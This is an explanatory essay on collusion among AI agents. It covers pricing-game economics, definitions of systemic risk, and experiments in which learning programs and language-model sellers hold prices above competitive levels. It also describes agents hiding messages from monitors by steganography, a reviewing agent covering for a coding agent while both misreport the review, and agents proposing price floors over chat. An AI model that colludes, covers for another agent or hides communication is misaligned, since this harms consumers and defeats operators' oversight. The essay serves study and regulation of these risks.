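# Collusion among AI agents as a systemic risk, and how regulation could address it

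## What it means for AI agents to collude

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as setting a price or sending an order, with little human direction. Agents collude when they cooperate in a way that benefits them or their operators at the expense of others whom the cooperation should not harm. In the usual example, two shops let software set their prices. Each owner asks the software only for profit, and the customers of both shops end up paying more than they would if the shops competed. Collusion also includes agents cooperating against the people they work for. Competition authorities and AI safety researchers both study collusion among agents, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. It is hard to discuss whether collusion could endanger a whole market, or only the customers of a few firms, without first distinguishing it from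 several things that resemble it.

An agent is a system that works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government's industry department, describes the loop as planning a step, acting, observing the result and planning again. In most new agents, a language model does the planning and the software around it turns the plan into orders, clicks or code, but a plain rule-based program can also run such a loop. Each agent has a developer, the company that trains the model; a deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work; and a user, the person on whose behalf it acts. "Operator" covers both deployer and user.

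Agents with different owners already interact in a few settings. Major retailers use pricing systems from vendors such as Revionics, which change prices many times a day in response to rivals' live prices. Tesla's Autobidder trades power from the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, and Meta's and Google's advertising systems place bids in auctions that clear in milliseconds. Contributors to the open-source project OpenClaw use coding agents to write much of their shared codebase. In purchasing, usually only one side uses an agent. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed limits, but humans still respond for the suppliers, and agents that negotiate freight rates mostly deal with human carriers. Reid and colleagues, who collected these examples in mid-2026, also note that the advertising systems do not yet use language models. Apart from code, agents with different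 owners interact mostly through prices and bids, which are harder to interpret as promises than sentences are.

### Collusion among the ways agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of agents by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how closely their goals agree. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot act together. In one of the report's experiments, two driving models, one trained on American rules and the other on Indian rules, had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One yielded to the right and the other to the left, and they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

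Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals fail to cooperate and end up worse off than necessary. For example, in GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a polluted river, even the best models of the time sustained the resource in only 54% of runs. Collusion occurs when agents do cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where other people rely on them not to. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect collusion to ease, and the same abilities may make it worse.

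There is no agreed definition of collusion. Hammond and colleagues define it generally as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, and for AI simply as unwanted cooperation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from a coordinated departure from rules or norms. Secrecy and rule-breaking are both poor tests for software. Two pricing agents can keep a price high in public view, and they may break no rule, because existing legislation may not cover them. Intent is an even worse test, because it is unclear what it would mean for a simple trading algorithm to intend anything. The definition at the start of this section doesn't require secrecy, rule-breaking or intent, but each of its parts still excludes some cases.

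One such part is that the agents benefit. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million, and nobody profited (Hammond and colleagues recount the episode). *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports a similar result from a laboratory market, where sellers running a GPT model drifted above the price a monopolist would choose, never settled, and captured none of the monopoly profit. A high price alone is therefore not collusion. The agents must also cooperate, which means that each forgoes something, such as a sale it could win by undercutting, because the other does the same. Economists look for signs of cooperation in how rivals respond to a price cut. If they punish the cut and prices then climb back, the restraint was probably mutual.

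The remaining part, about people whom the cooperation should not harm, requires a judgement about the setting that price data cannot settle. In 2025 thirteen banks took part in a trial by the payments network Swift in which they pooled patterns, but not customer data, to catch fraudsters. These rival banks cooperated at the fraudsters' expense, but nobody would call it collusion, because fraudsters have no claim to protection. Idowu and colleagues call distinguishing collusion from acceptable cooperation the boundary problem, and they consider it unsolved.

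Collusion is explicit when agents reach it through an exchanged understanding, and tacit when they reach it only by watching and responding to one another's conduct. The second term comes from economics and can mislead a lawyer. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, concede that "tacit coordination" might be a better name, since the firms need not communicate or collude in any legal sense. (What the law means by an agreement is a question of its own.)

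AI agents blur the division further. Experiments have shown that agents told not to share sensitive information can hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather, an example given in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's post *AI and collusion* (2026). Reid and colleagues treat such steganography, the hiding of one message in another, as a separate kind of collusion because a monitor that reads the messages will miss it. It seems simpler to call it explicit collusion that is hard to detect, since the agents have communicated an understanding even if their messages looked harmless. A bid whose amount doubles as a signal is harder to classify because it is both conduct and a message.

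Cases of collusion also differ in who is harmed. When agents collude against a market, customers lose and the deployers gain. Reid and colleagues stress that this is unusual, since most agent failures hurt the organisation that deployed the agent and so give it a reason to fix them. When agents collude against their own operators, the deployer is among those harmed and would want to know. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing teams of language-model agents meant to serve one joint goal, includes tests in which merely adding a private channel between otherwise benign agents could increase collusion. Hammond and colleagues call agents that collude against their operators jointly misaligned, because the agents' aims may not conflict with one another but they share an aim that their operators would reject. Several proposals for making advanced AI safe have one model check another's work,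 and they depend on the two models not colluding.

### Why holding a price can pay

A small game, based on Ivaldi and colleagues, illustrates the economics of collusion against a market. Two sellers offer the same product. Each unit costs 10 to supply, and buyers take 100 units per round at a price of 20, so the sellers make a profit of 1,000, or 500 each.

If the sellers competed only once, the price of 20 would not last. A seller that cut its price to 19.99 would take every buyer and earn 999 instead of 500. Its rival could then go to 19.98, and so on down to 10, below which they would sell at a loss. Independent competition would produce a price of 10 in this market, and any higher price is supracompetitive.

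Now let the sellers meet round after round, and let each follow a simple rule: charge 20 as long as everyone has done so, and charge 10 for ever after the first undercut. How much a seller minds the punishment depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that keeps to 20 earns a stream worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500 / (1 − δ).

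A seller that undercuts earns nearly 1,000 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to 20 is the better course, or at least no worse, if

500 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping to the price is worth 5,000, five times the gain from cheating. At 0.4, it is worth only 833, so the seller cheats. The threat of a price war is credible because a seller whose rival charges 10 can do no better than charge 10 too. The sellers can keep to the price without communicating, as long as each sees the other's price and expects a cut to start a price war.

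With n sellers the prize for cheating stays at nearly 1,000, since the cheat takes the whole market, but each honest share shrinks to 1,000/n. The comparison becomes

(1,000/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

For eight sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. It does not depend on the size of the market, so it would be the same with a profit of a million per round. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate R per round, so that δ = 1/(1 + R), the condition for n sellers becomes R ≤ 1/(n − 1).

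| Sellers | Profit per seller and round at a price of 20 | Lowest discount factor that sustains the price | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 3 | 333 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 4 | 250 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 8 | 125 | 0.875 | 14% |

Collusion is harder to sustain when sellers have unequal market shares. Ivaldi and colleagues show that collusion between two sellers depends on the smaller one's willingness to continue, because it has more to gain from taking the whole market and less to lose in a price war. If its share is s, it needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s, so a seller with a tenth of the market needs at least 0.9.

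These thresholds are easier to meet when rounds are shorter. A round is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond to it, which may be a year for firms that print an annual catalogue but is a day for agents that check each other's prices daily. At a yearly interest rate of 10%, the discount factor per day is about 0.9997, which under the formula would let some 3,800 sellers sustain the price of 20. Collusion among that many sellers is implausible, so a lack of patience is not what prevents it once software sets the prices.

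The condition specifies when a high price can last, not whether sellers will ever find it, and Ivaldi and colleagues admit that theory is little help in predicting which outcome an industry will reach. Settling on a common price without talking gets harder as the number of sellers grows. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient language-model sellers priced 22% above the competitive benchmark, but adding sellers, up to five, delayed collusion and made it less robust. Sellers must also be able to see one another's prices, and outsiders must find it hard to enter, since a newcomer charging 15 in the example would take every customer.

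### Four hard cases

If two shops use copies of one model and both copies set a price of 20, the prices may match because the copies think alike rather than because of strategy. Agents show correlated behaviour when they act alike without cooperating, because they share a model, data or instructions. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by asking people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a letter or a city. With no reward for matching, two copies of a model gave the same answer more often than two people did. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies still agreed 27% of the time and people only 4%. Copies therefore respond to incentives, but they sometimes match even when matching lowers their reward, so two identical prices are weak evidence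 of anything beyond a shared origin.

Lowering one seller's price shows whether two copies of the same AI agent are colluding or merely behaving alike. If the other copy keeps charging 20, they were merely alike. If it responds with a price war and both later return to 20, each was holding its price because the other did, which is tacit collusion.

This test could miss one kind of cooperation. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument, which the writer Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality, in which an agent facing its own copy reasons that the copy will make the same choice it does. The agent would therefore keep the price high even in a single round, without watching or responding to the other. There is little evidence for this so far. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they were facing an identical copy, the models wrote different things about the other player but acted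 much as before, though these were matching games and not markets.

Rivals that use the same pricing vendor are harder to judge, because the answer depends on what information passes through the vendor. If each seller's tool uses only that seller's own records and public prices, and optimises for that seller's own profit, the sellers share a method and their prices may move together, which is correlated behaviour. If the vendor uses one client's confidential data to shape another client's recommendation, it becomes a hub through which rivals share information. The CMA calls this hub-and-spoke collusion, and warns that such exchanges can sustain high prices even when the firms have agreed nothing. Under the definition used here, it is collusion if the sellers hold back from competing because of what they learn through the hub, and it is explicit because they have exchanged information, even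 if indirectly.

In March 2026, the CMA announced an inquiry into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared competitively sensitive information through a tool operated by the data company CoStar, according to *CMA focus on AI and competition law*, a briefing by the law firm TLT. So far these are suspicions. Even if all three hotel chains used the tool, that would prove little without knowing what information it passed between them.

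Collusion is easiest to identify when agents agree on a price floor in messages. If one writes that it will not go below 18, the other accepts, and both keep to it, this is explicit collusion, whether or not any human knew. In the nearest real case, people made the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2016 that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. If agents had made the same agreement without people, the effect on buyers would have been the same, though who is answerable would change.

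Agents might agree on a price of 18, only for one of them to charge 17 in the next round. The agreement doesn't change the payoffs in the pricing game, so an impatient seller gains as much by undercutting an agreed price as by undercutting a habitual one. *Colosseum* separates attempted collusion from direct and hidden collusion because agents may not do what they say. A price floor that no agent follows doesn't harm buyers, but an investigator would still want to see the messages.

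In the fourth case, which does not involve prices, one agent writes code for a company and another reviews it. The reviewer approves work that it has not tested, the writer reports that the review was thorough, and both finish their tasks on time. If each covers for the other in this way, they are colluding against their operators. The innocent explanation is again a common origin. A reviewer built on the same model as the writer may overlook a fault because both have the same blind spot. To test this, one can give the reviewer the same faulty code under a stranger's name. A reviewer with a blind spot would miss the fault again, while one that catches it this time was covering for the writer. Such evidence supports only an inference about conduct. *Colosseum* likewise infers collusion from behaviour rather than intent, and its audits assume that the auditor already knows which agents belong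 to the coalition, which a deployer seldom would.

Regulators need different remedies for collusion and correlated behaviour. Reid and colleagues propose countering collusion by monitoring the agents' messages and written reasoning, and by closing the channels through which they could conspire. The marketplace has to make these controls compulsory because deployers profit from going without them. Reid and colleagues propose countering correlated decisions that destabilise a market with compulsory delays between decision and action, and with circuit breakers that halt trading. Neither measure depends on finding a culprit. A fine would do little about a blind spot that a thousand deployers share because they bought from the same developer. Idowu and colleagues also warn that heavy sanctions on anything resembling coordination would deter firms from letting their agents cooperate in useful ways.

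The distinction between tacit and explicit collusion matters less for some regulatory powers than for others. In a market investigation, the CMA may be able to remedy harmful coordination without showing that the firms reached any understanding, tacit or explicit. But to punish a firm for an agreement, it has to show that there was one. Price data alone is not enough to show this, because two sellers whose prices move together may be colluding, sharing a vendor, or running the same model without regard for each other.

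## When a risk is systemic and not merely widespread

A systemic risk is the risk that a system many people depend on stops working properly, through spreading or simultaneous failure that no single participant can prevent. Harm can be widespread without meeting this definition. Suppose a regulator establishes that the pricing agents of two petrol stations are colluding, and then finds the same thing in a thousand other towns. Drivers across the country overpay, but they can still buy petrol, and a thousand separate investigations could in principle end the collusion. Whether agent collusion ever poses a systemic risk depends partly on the facts and partly on the definition, because financial regulators, EU law and AI researchers use the term differently.

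### Three definitions

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. After the crisis that began in 2007, the G20 governments wanted to know which institutions and markets they should regard as systemically important. Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates regulators) responded with *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. The underlying problem is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision. Each bank weighs its own risk against its own return and leaves out what its failure would do to everyone else.

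A fall in share prices can make households poorer and even cause a recession, but the IMF, BIS and FSB exclude this from their definition as a wealth effect unless the fall also disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks until they lend less. A sharp rise in the cost of a service counts as a disruption, even if the service is still available.

The IMF, BIS and FSB judge an institution's systemic importance by its size, whether others could take over its services, and its connections, through which distress at one firm makes distress at others more likely. Most of their guidance concerns links between institutions, but they add that small institutions with similar business models can get into trouble at the same moment and then matter as much as one large one, even if no contract links them. AI agents that share a model could be in the same position, even if they never deal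 with one another.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean something else. *Article 3*, point 65, limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". General-purpose models can do many different tasks, as large language models can, and their capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, says systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Later amendments added terms to *Article 3* but did not change this definition.

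Applying the Act's definition therefore means examining a single model. If a few hundred simple pricing programs together brought down an electricity market, the event would fall outside the definition, because none of them is a general-purpose model, let alone an advanced one. Recital 110, in the preamble, is somewhat wider. It mentions "the effects of interaction and tool use" and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. But it treats these as things a general-purpose model might cause, and its example of interaction is a model's capacity to control physical systems, not its dealings with other agents. The Act's additional duties for developers depend on this classification.

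The Act has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for breaches of EU law that harm people in several member states, such as when one operator engages in the same unlawful practice in at least three of them at once. Whether a breach qualifies depends on the number of countries involved, and it can qualify without causing any system to stop working.

Researchers who study groups of agents start from how the agents interact. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a survey from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, defines a systemic risk as the risk of events that significantly impair a socio-technical system (people and technology organised to produce some result) or a large part of it, or that may seriously damage social values, assets or goods. The survey concentrates on emergent risks, which arise from the interaction and which nobody could deduce from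 any one agent. Tacit collusion is one of the seventeen risks it identifies.

The last part of this definition makes it too broad. If serious damage to assets is enough, a large overcharge is systemic even when every market keeps working, and the petrol station case would qualify. The definition at the start of this section requires a breakdown, as the financial definition does, but like the survey's definition, it does not require any single model to be advanced.

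### A hundred agents and one flaw

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether failures come together. Take a hundred agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them fail is

C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of a hundred. Adding this up from k = 20 to k = 100 gives the chance that 20 or more fail on the same day, which is about 2.5 in 10²⁰. One would expect to wait millions of times the age of the universe for such a day.

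Now suppose that the agents have no individual faults but share one flaw, which has a 1% chance of being triggered each day. All hundred then fail together about once every hundred days. The average is still one failure per day, so if every failure causes the same loss, the expected loss is the same as before.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
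| Chance of a day with no failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that 5 or more fail | 0.34% | 1% |
| Chance that 20 or more fail | 2.5 in 10²⁰ | 1% |
| Average failures on the worst 1% of days | 4.4 | 100 |

The agents with the shared flaw usually look better. Over thirty days, they have about a 74% chance of having no failures, while the independent agents are almost certain to have some. A supervisor who judged them by a month of incident reports would probably prefer the dangerous group.

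Agents can all fail together even if a shared flaw accounts for only part of their risk. Suppose each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If a tenth of that chance comes from a flaw they all share and the rest from causes specific to each agent, all hundred will still fail together about once in a thousand days.

Adding agents helps only if they fail independently. In that case, an average of 4.4% of agents fail on the worst 1% of days when there are a hundred of them, and about 1.3% when there are ten thousand. With the shared flaw, all of them fail on those days, however many there are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives the more general result that when many agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding agents does not lower. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve system but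 write in their own names. Their numbers are illustrative, and they leave open how high the floor is for real agents.

Using several models makes it more likely that some agents will fail, but much less likely that all of them will. If the hundred agents are split evenly among three models with independent flaws, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure, the chance that at least one group fails rises to about 3%. But each group has at most 34 agents, and the chance that all hundred fail drops to one in a million.

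The real market is close to this. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. If the three had equal shares, a flaw common to one provider's models could affect more than a quarter of all deployments. This worries insurers because they can cover scattered losses from premiums, but a shared flaw produces claims on many policies at once. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by an upstream model provider's failure.

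So far this is only correlated behaviour, since agents can share a flaw without cooperating. The calculation is relevant to collusion if the agents share a readiness to collude, so that many groups of them start colluding at the same time.

### The argument in four premises

The argument for calling agent collusion systemic has four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Agents reach collusive outcomes without instruction.
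2. Shared models, or contact between agents, make this happen in many places at once.
3. The harm impairs something that outsiders depend on.
4. No single developer, deployer or user can prevent it by its own care.

If agents colluded only when someone told them to, every case would have a culprit whom competition authorities would know how to handle. To confirm the premise that agents collude without instruction, an experimenter would give them no goal except profit and look for the price war and recovery that mark tacit collusion. This pattern should also persist when the wording of the instructions, the mix of models and the number of sellers change, and something similar should appear in data from real markets. If collusion vanished under small, realistic changes, the premise would be in doubt. Keppo and colleagues found that extra sellers delayed and weakened collusion, which is a reason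 to take that possibility seriously.

Concentration among AI providers is weaker evidence than it looks that collusion would arise in many places at once. Deployers who share a provider may use different models, and each adds its own instructions, tools and data. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) still expect agents with similar models and overlapping training data to converge on similar strategies without collaborating, and to move markets faster than earlier herding did. They contrast this with correlated behaviour among humans, which they say is always intentional. That seems wrong, since the IMF, BIS and FSB had already described institutions falling into distress together merely because they resembled one another.

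Timing would be better evidence. If agents working for unrelated deployers in unrelated markets all began keeping their prices high within a week of an update to the model they share, this would be hard to explain without the model. If episodes instead began at scattered times and depended on local details, such as how many sellers a market had, they would resemble the independent failures in the table, and even thousands of them would not make the risk systemic.

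Contact between agents could have the same effect as a shared model. In part of Nagaraj and Lee's theory, agents defer to one another, so misbehaviour by some makes misbehaviour by the others more likely. If they defer more under stress, they can fail together even without a common shock. A sign of this in practice would be collusion that spreads from one market to another through an agent active in both.

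To test the premise about outsiders, an investigator would have to look at quantities and services as well as prices, and establish whether supply fell short, a check stopped working, or people who had never dealt with the colluding agents suffered. A large number of victims is not enough. The size of the first loss is also a poor guide to the total damage. Trout and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They compare this to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction and grounded aircraft. If collusion only raises bills, and customers can go elsewhere, the premise fails and the harm is limited to consumers, though possibly on a very large scale.

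A single party probably could not prevent the harm. A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while users know how they will use the model but not where it is weak. Reed and colleagues suggest that commercial confidentiality keeps the parties from sharing what they know, and that some risks arise only when their technologies interact. Darius and colleagues cite experiments in which the behaviour of a group of language models did not follow from tests of each model alone. A group of agents may therefore be unsafe even if each agent passes its own tests.

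Deployers also have too little incentive to prevent systemic harm, because much of the damage falls on others. If a precaution costs a deployer $300, saves it $200 and saves everyone else $5,000, a deployer that counts only its own costs will not take it. Nagaraj and Lee find such underinvestment in a model of cyber attacks that spread between firms, and the shortfall grows with the damage that one firm's failure can do to the system.

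But this premise is weaker than it seems. In the two-seller game, either seller could end the high price tomorrow by charging 10. Each has the power to prevent the collusion but lacks the incentive, because it would lose money by doing so.

Evidence that collusion spreads through one shared model weakens the claim that no single party could prevent it, because the model's developer might be able to stop all of it by taking care. The claim can still be true if the collusion does not show up when the developer tests one agent at a time, or if it arises between models from different developers. Researchers could test this by retraining one model not to hold prices. If that ended the collusion wherever deployers used the model, the law might only need to make its developer liable.

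### Higher prices and broken systems

The strongest objection to calling collusion a systemic risk is that price-fixing moves money from buyers to sellers but seldom impairs a service. In the two-seller game, buyers who pay 20 instead of 10 for 100 units lose 1,000 per round, and the sellers gain the same amount. Some value disappears if the high price drives buyers away. Suppose 120 units would have sold at 10, and the 20 missing buyers valued the product at 15 on average. They forgo an average gain of 5 each, or 100 in total, compared with the transfer of 1,000. This is bad for buyers, but it resembles the wealth effects that the financial definition excludes. Collusion in a thousand such markets would increase the total loss but still not impair a service.

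This objection seems right for most consumer goods. The financial definition allows a limited reply because it counts a sharp increase in the cost of a service as a disruption, but only if the increase results from damage to the system and threatens the wider economy. A collusive price for payment services might meet both conditions, unlike a collusive price for posters.

Collusion can also disable a safeguard, such as one agent's review of another's work. Suppose a coding agent puts a serious fault into 1% of its changes and a reviewing agent misses 1% of those faults. If the reviewer's misses are independent of what the writer does, one change in 10,000 goes live with a serious fault, but if the reviewer covers for the writer, one in 100 does. The software's users then lose a protection they were counting on, even though nobody pays a higher price.

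Collusion can also distort a price that outsiders use as a signal. Darius and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical electricity market, in which companies called aggregators pool the solar panels, batteries and appliances of many homes and sell their combined capacity. One aggregator's agent raises its price slightly. A rival's agent detects the increase and raises its own price, because it can keep its market share at a higher margin. The first agent treats this as confirmation and raises its price again. So far, this is an ordinary transfer of money from customers to sellers.

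Darius and colleagues also argue that such collusion endangers the grid. They say small disturbances can upset the high price, and collusion can combine with herding, in which trading agents imitate one another and drive prices away from the real cost of power. The step from high prices to an unstable grid is the least developed part of their scenario. Collusion could threaten the grid more directly through the reserves that aggregators also sell, which the grid operator needs when a power station fails. Agents that kept the price up by withholding capacity would leave the operator with less to call on. A resulting blackout would affect people who had never bought anything from the aggregators.

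How widely this reply applies depends on whether outsiders have a substitute, which is also one of the criteria in the 2009 guidance. A company that also has people test its software would probably catch some of what a colluding AI reviewer let through. A traveller can avoid two colluding hotels by staying in the next town. A grid operator has no such choice in the seconds after a power station fails, because it can use only the reserves it has already arranged.

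## Whether AI agents collude without being told to

The colluding electricity aggregators and code reviewers described above are hypothetical. Experiments can test whether real agents start to collude when their instructions mention only profit, and economists ran such experiments before language models could set prices.

### Learning programs and petrol stations

The standard experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Two pricing programs competed in a simulated market where the products differed slightly, so a seller who charged more than its rival lost some customers but not all. Each unit cost 1 to supply. According to Lee, who later used the same market, two competing sellers would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.93.

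The programs used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation it can recognise, such as the prices both sellers charged in the last round. Each entry estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price. After a round, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

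The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is the discount factor from the pricing game. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random. The rule contains nothing about cooperating with a rival.

Given enough time, two Q-learning programs settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other did too, and over the following rounds both raised their prices back up. Economists look for this pattern of price war and recovery as a sign of tacit collusion, and the programs learned it by trial and error.

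Programs that experiment too little can also end up with high prices that only look collusive, as Abada and Lambin (2023) show in *Artificial intelligence: Can seemingly collusive outcomes be avoided?* Suppose a program tries cutting its price to 1.60 once, in a round when its rival is testing 1.50. It earns little, lowers its estimate for 1.60 and rarely tries that price again. Its price then stays high because it never learned that undercutting is profitable, whereas a colluding program keeps its price high because it has learned that undercutting starts a price war. The price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed count against this explanation for their own programs, but Lee describes the wider question as still in dispute.

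Whether agents collude without being told to depends heavily on how they learn. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs with one another and with copies of themselves, in a harsher market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. After ten million rounds, prices had fallen to roughly the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB, which gives extra weight to prices it has seldom tried. When UCB played its own copy, the price stayed close to the maximum, although UCB makes no estimate of how a rival will respond to a price cut. The slower kinds of program typically needed about 600,000 rounds to settle, which would take 68 years in a shop that changes its price every hour.

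Pricing software in real use seems to have raised prices anyway. In *Algorithmic pricing and competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations. Stations do not announce which software they use, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Lee reports that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. If the software had only judged demand better, a single adopter should have benefited too, so the programs were probably responding to each other.

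This is the best evidence from a real market, but it does not quite establish that the software colluded without instruction, because prices don't show what rules the software followed. If a vendor had programmed it not to start price wars, or had used one station's data to advise the other, a person would have done part of the coordinating.

### Language models in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. The agents needed only 300 rounds because a language model does not have to learn a market from nothing. Before setting a price, each agent received both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a computer,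 and it could not send messages. Its instructions made long-run profit the top priority.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability. The second allowed for risky or aggressive options and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but they were much higher under the first, sometimes above what a monopolist would choose, and profits came close to a monopoly's. The added sentence gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version consistently answered, when asked, that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper who wrote one prompt rather than the other would have no reason to suspect that the choice affected competition.

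Fish and colleagues investigated why prices stayed high by rewinding the runs to an earlier round, replacing the agent's notes and letting it choose a price again. A note about avoiding a price war raised the agent's price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, and a note about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The agents' written plans therefore influence their prices, though price wars appear in only 239 of some 88,000 sentences.

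The agents' responses to actual price changes were mild. Under the first version of the instructions, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less charged about 1 cent less itself in the next round. It also kept 48% of any change in its own price from one round to the next, so if the rival stayed 10 cents lower for good, the agent's price would eventually fall by

1.03 / (1 − 0.484) ≈ 2 cents.

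In the two-seller game, by contrast, the threat of losing all later profit kept prices up. This method captured only responses to everyday price movements, and a deliberate, deep cut might have provoked a stronger one. Still, a response of 2 cents in 10 is too small to call a price war.

Lee found something similar with newer models. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, in 20 runs for each combination of models, using the cheapest version that each of four developers offered. Lee measures collusion by how much of the possible gain the sellers captured:

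(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Four Claude sellers captured 79% of it, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. When a rival newly undercut them, Claude and Gemini sellers cut their own prices about half the time in the first 30 rounds, but only about one time in five after that. Once prices had settled, they stayed high mostly because no seller tried to win customers, and a seller that did try would usually have gone unpunished.

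By the earlier test for two copies of one model, this behaviour is closer to inertia than to collusion. Customers pay the same either way, but a high price held up by inertia should be easier to bring down. When two DeepSeek sellers shared a market with two Gemini sellers, the DeepSeek sellers ended up charging 6 cents less on average and earned more, and the Gemini sellers rarely retaliated. The opening prices also suggest habit more than strategy. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price settled at 3.00, so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing.

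The information an agent sees matters at least as much as the model it runs on. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in the harsher market, where competition should push prices down to cost. Agents that saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices well above cost. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and set a spread of prices to draw from over the next 25 or 50 rounds, drove prices down to cost.

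Bichler and colleagues then changed these features one at a time, in the milder market. Asking for a spread of prices instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history lowered prices most, though each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely. Agents with the full record mentioned their opponent in at least 96% of their written notes, compared with at most 6% for agents that had a summary and couldn't see the rival's price. The deployer makes these choices, perhaps only to save on computing costs, so an audit of the model and its instructions could miss the settings that decide the outcome.

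Sellers can also collude by dividing the market between them. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee describes, had two GPT agents decide how much of two products to make. Each agent had lower costs for a different product. Without exchanging messages, each withdrew from the product that the other made more cheaply.

A divided market is evidence of collusion only if the firm that stays out could have sold there at a profit. As a hypothetical example, suppose two firms can each make two products, and each product's price is 100 minus the total quantity sold. The first product costs one firm 40 per unit and the other 50, and these costs are reversed for the second product. If the firms compete, the lower-cost producer of each product makes 23.3 units and the other makes 13.3. The price is 63.3, and each firm earns 722 from both products together. If each firm makes only the product it can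 produce at lower cost, it sells 30 units at 70 and earns 900. A firm could then earn an extra 100 in a round by also making 10 units of the other product, so it gives up profit that round by staying out. But if the higher-cost producer's unit cost were 70 or more, it would stay out under ordinary competition too.

### Agents that can send messages

When agents can write to one another, some of them propose price-fixing outright. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, Mazur ran auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. The agents' goal was to maximise their total profit. The instructions described a chat channel without suggesting any use for it, and the agents could stay silent. Sellers running on models from every major developer used the channel to propose minimum prices, and some took turns winning.

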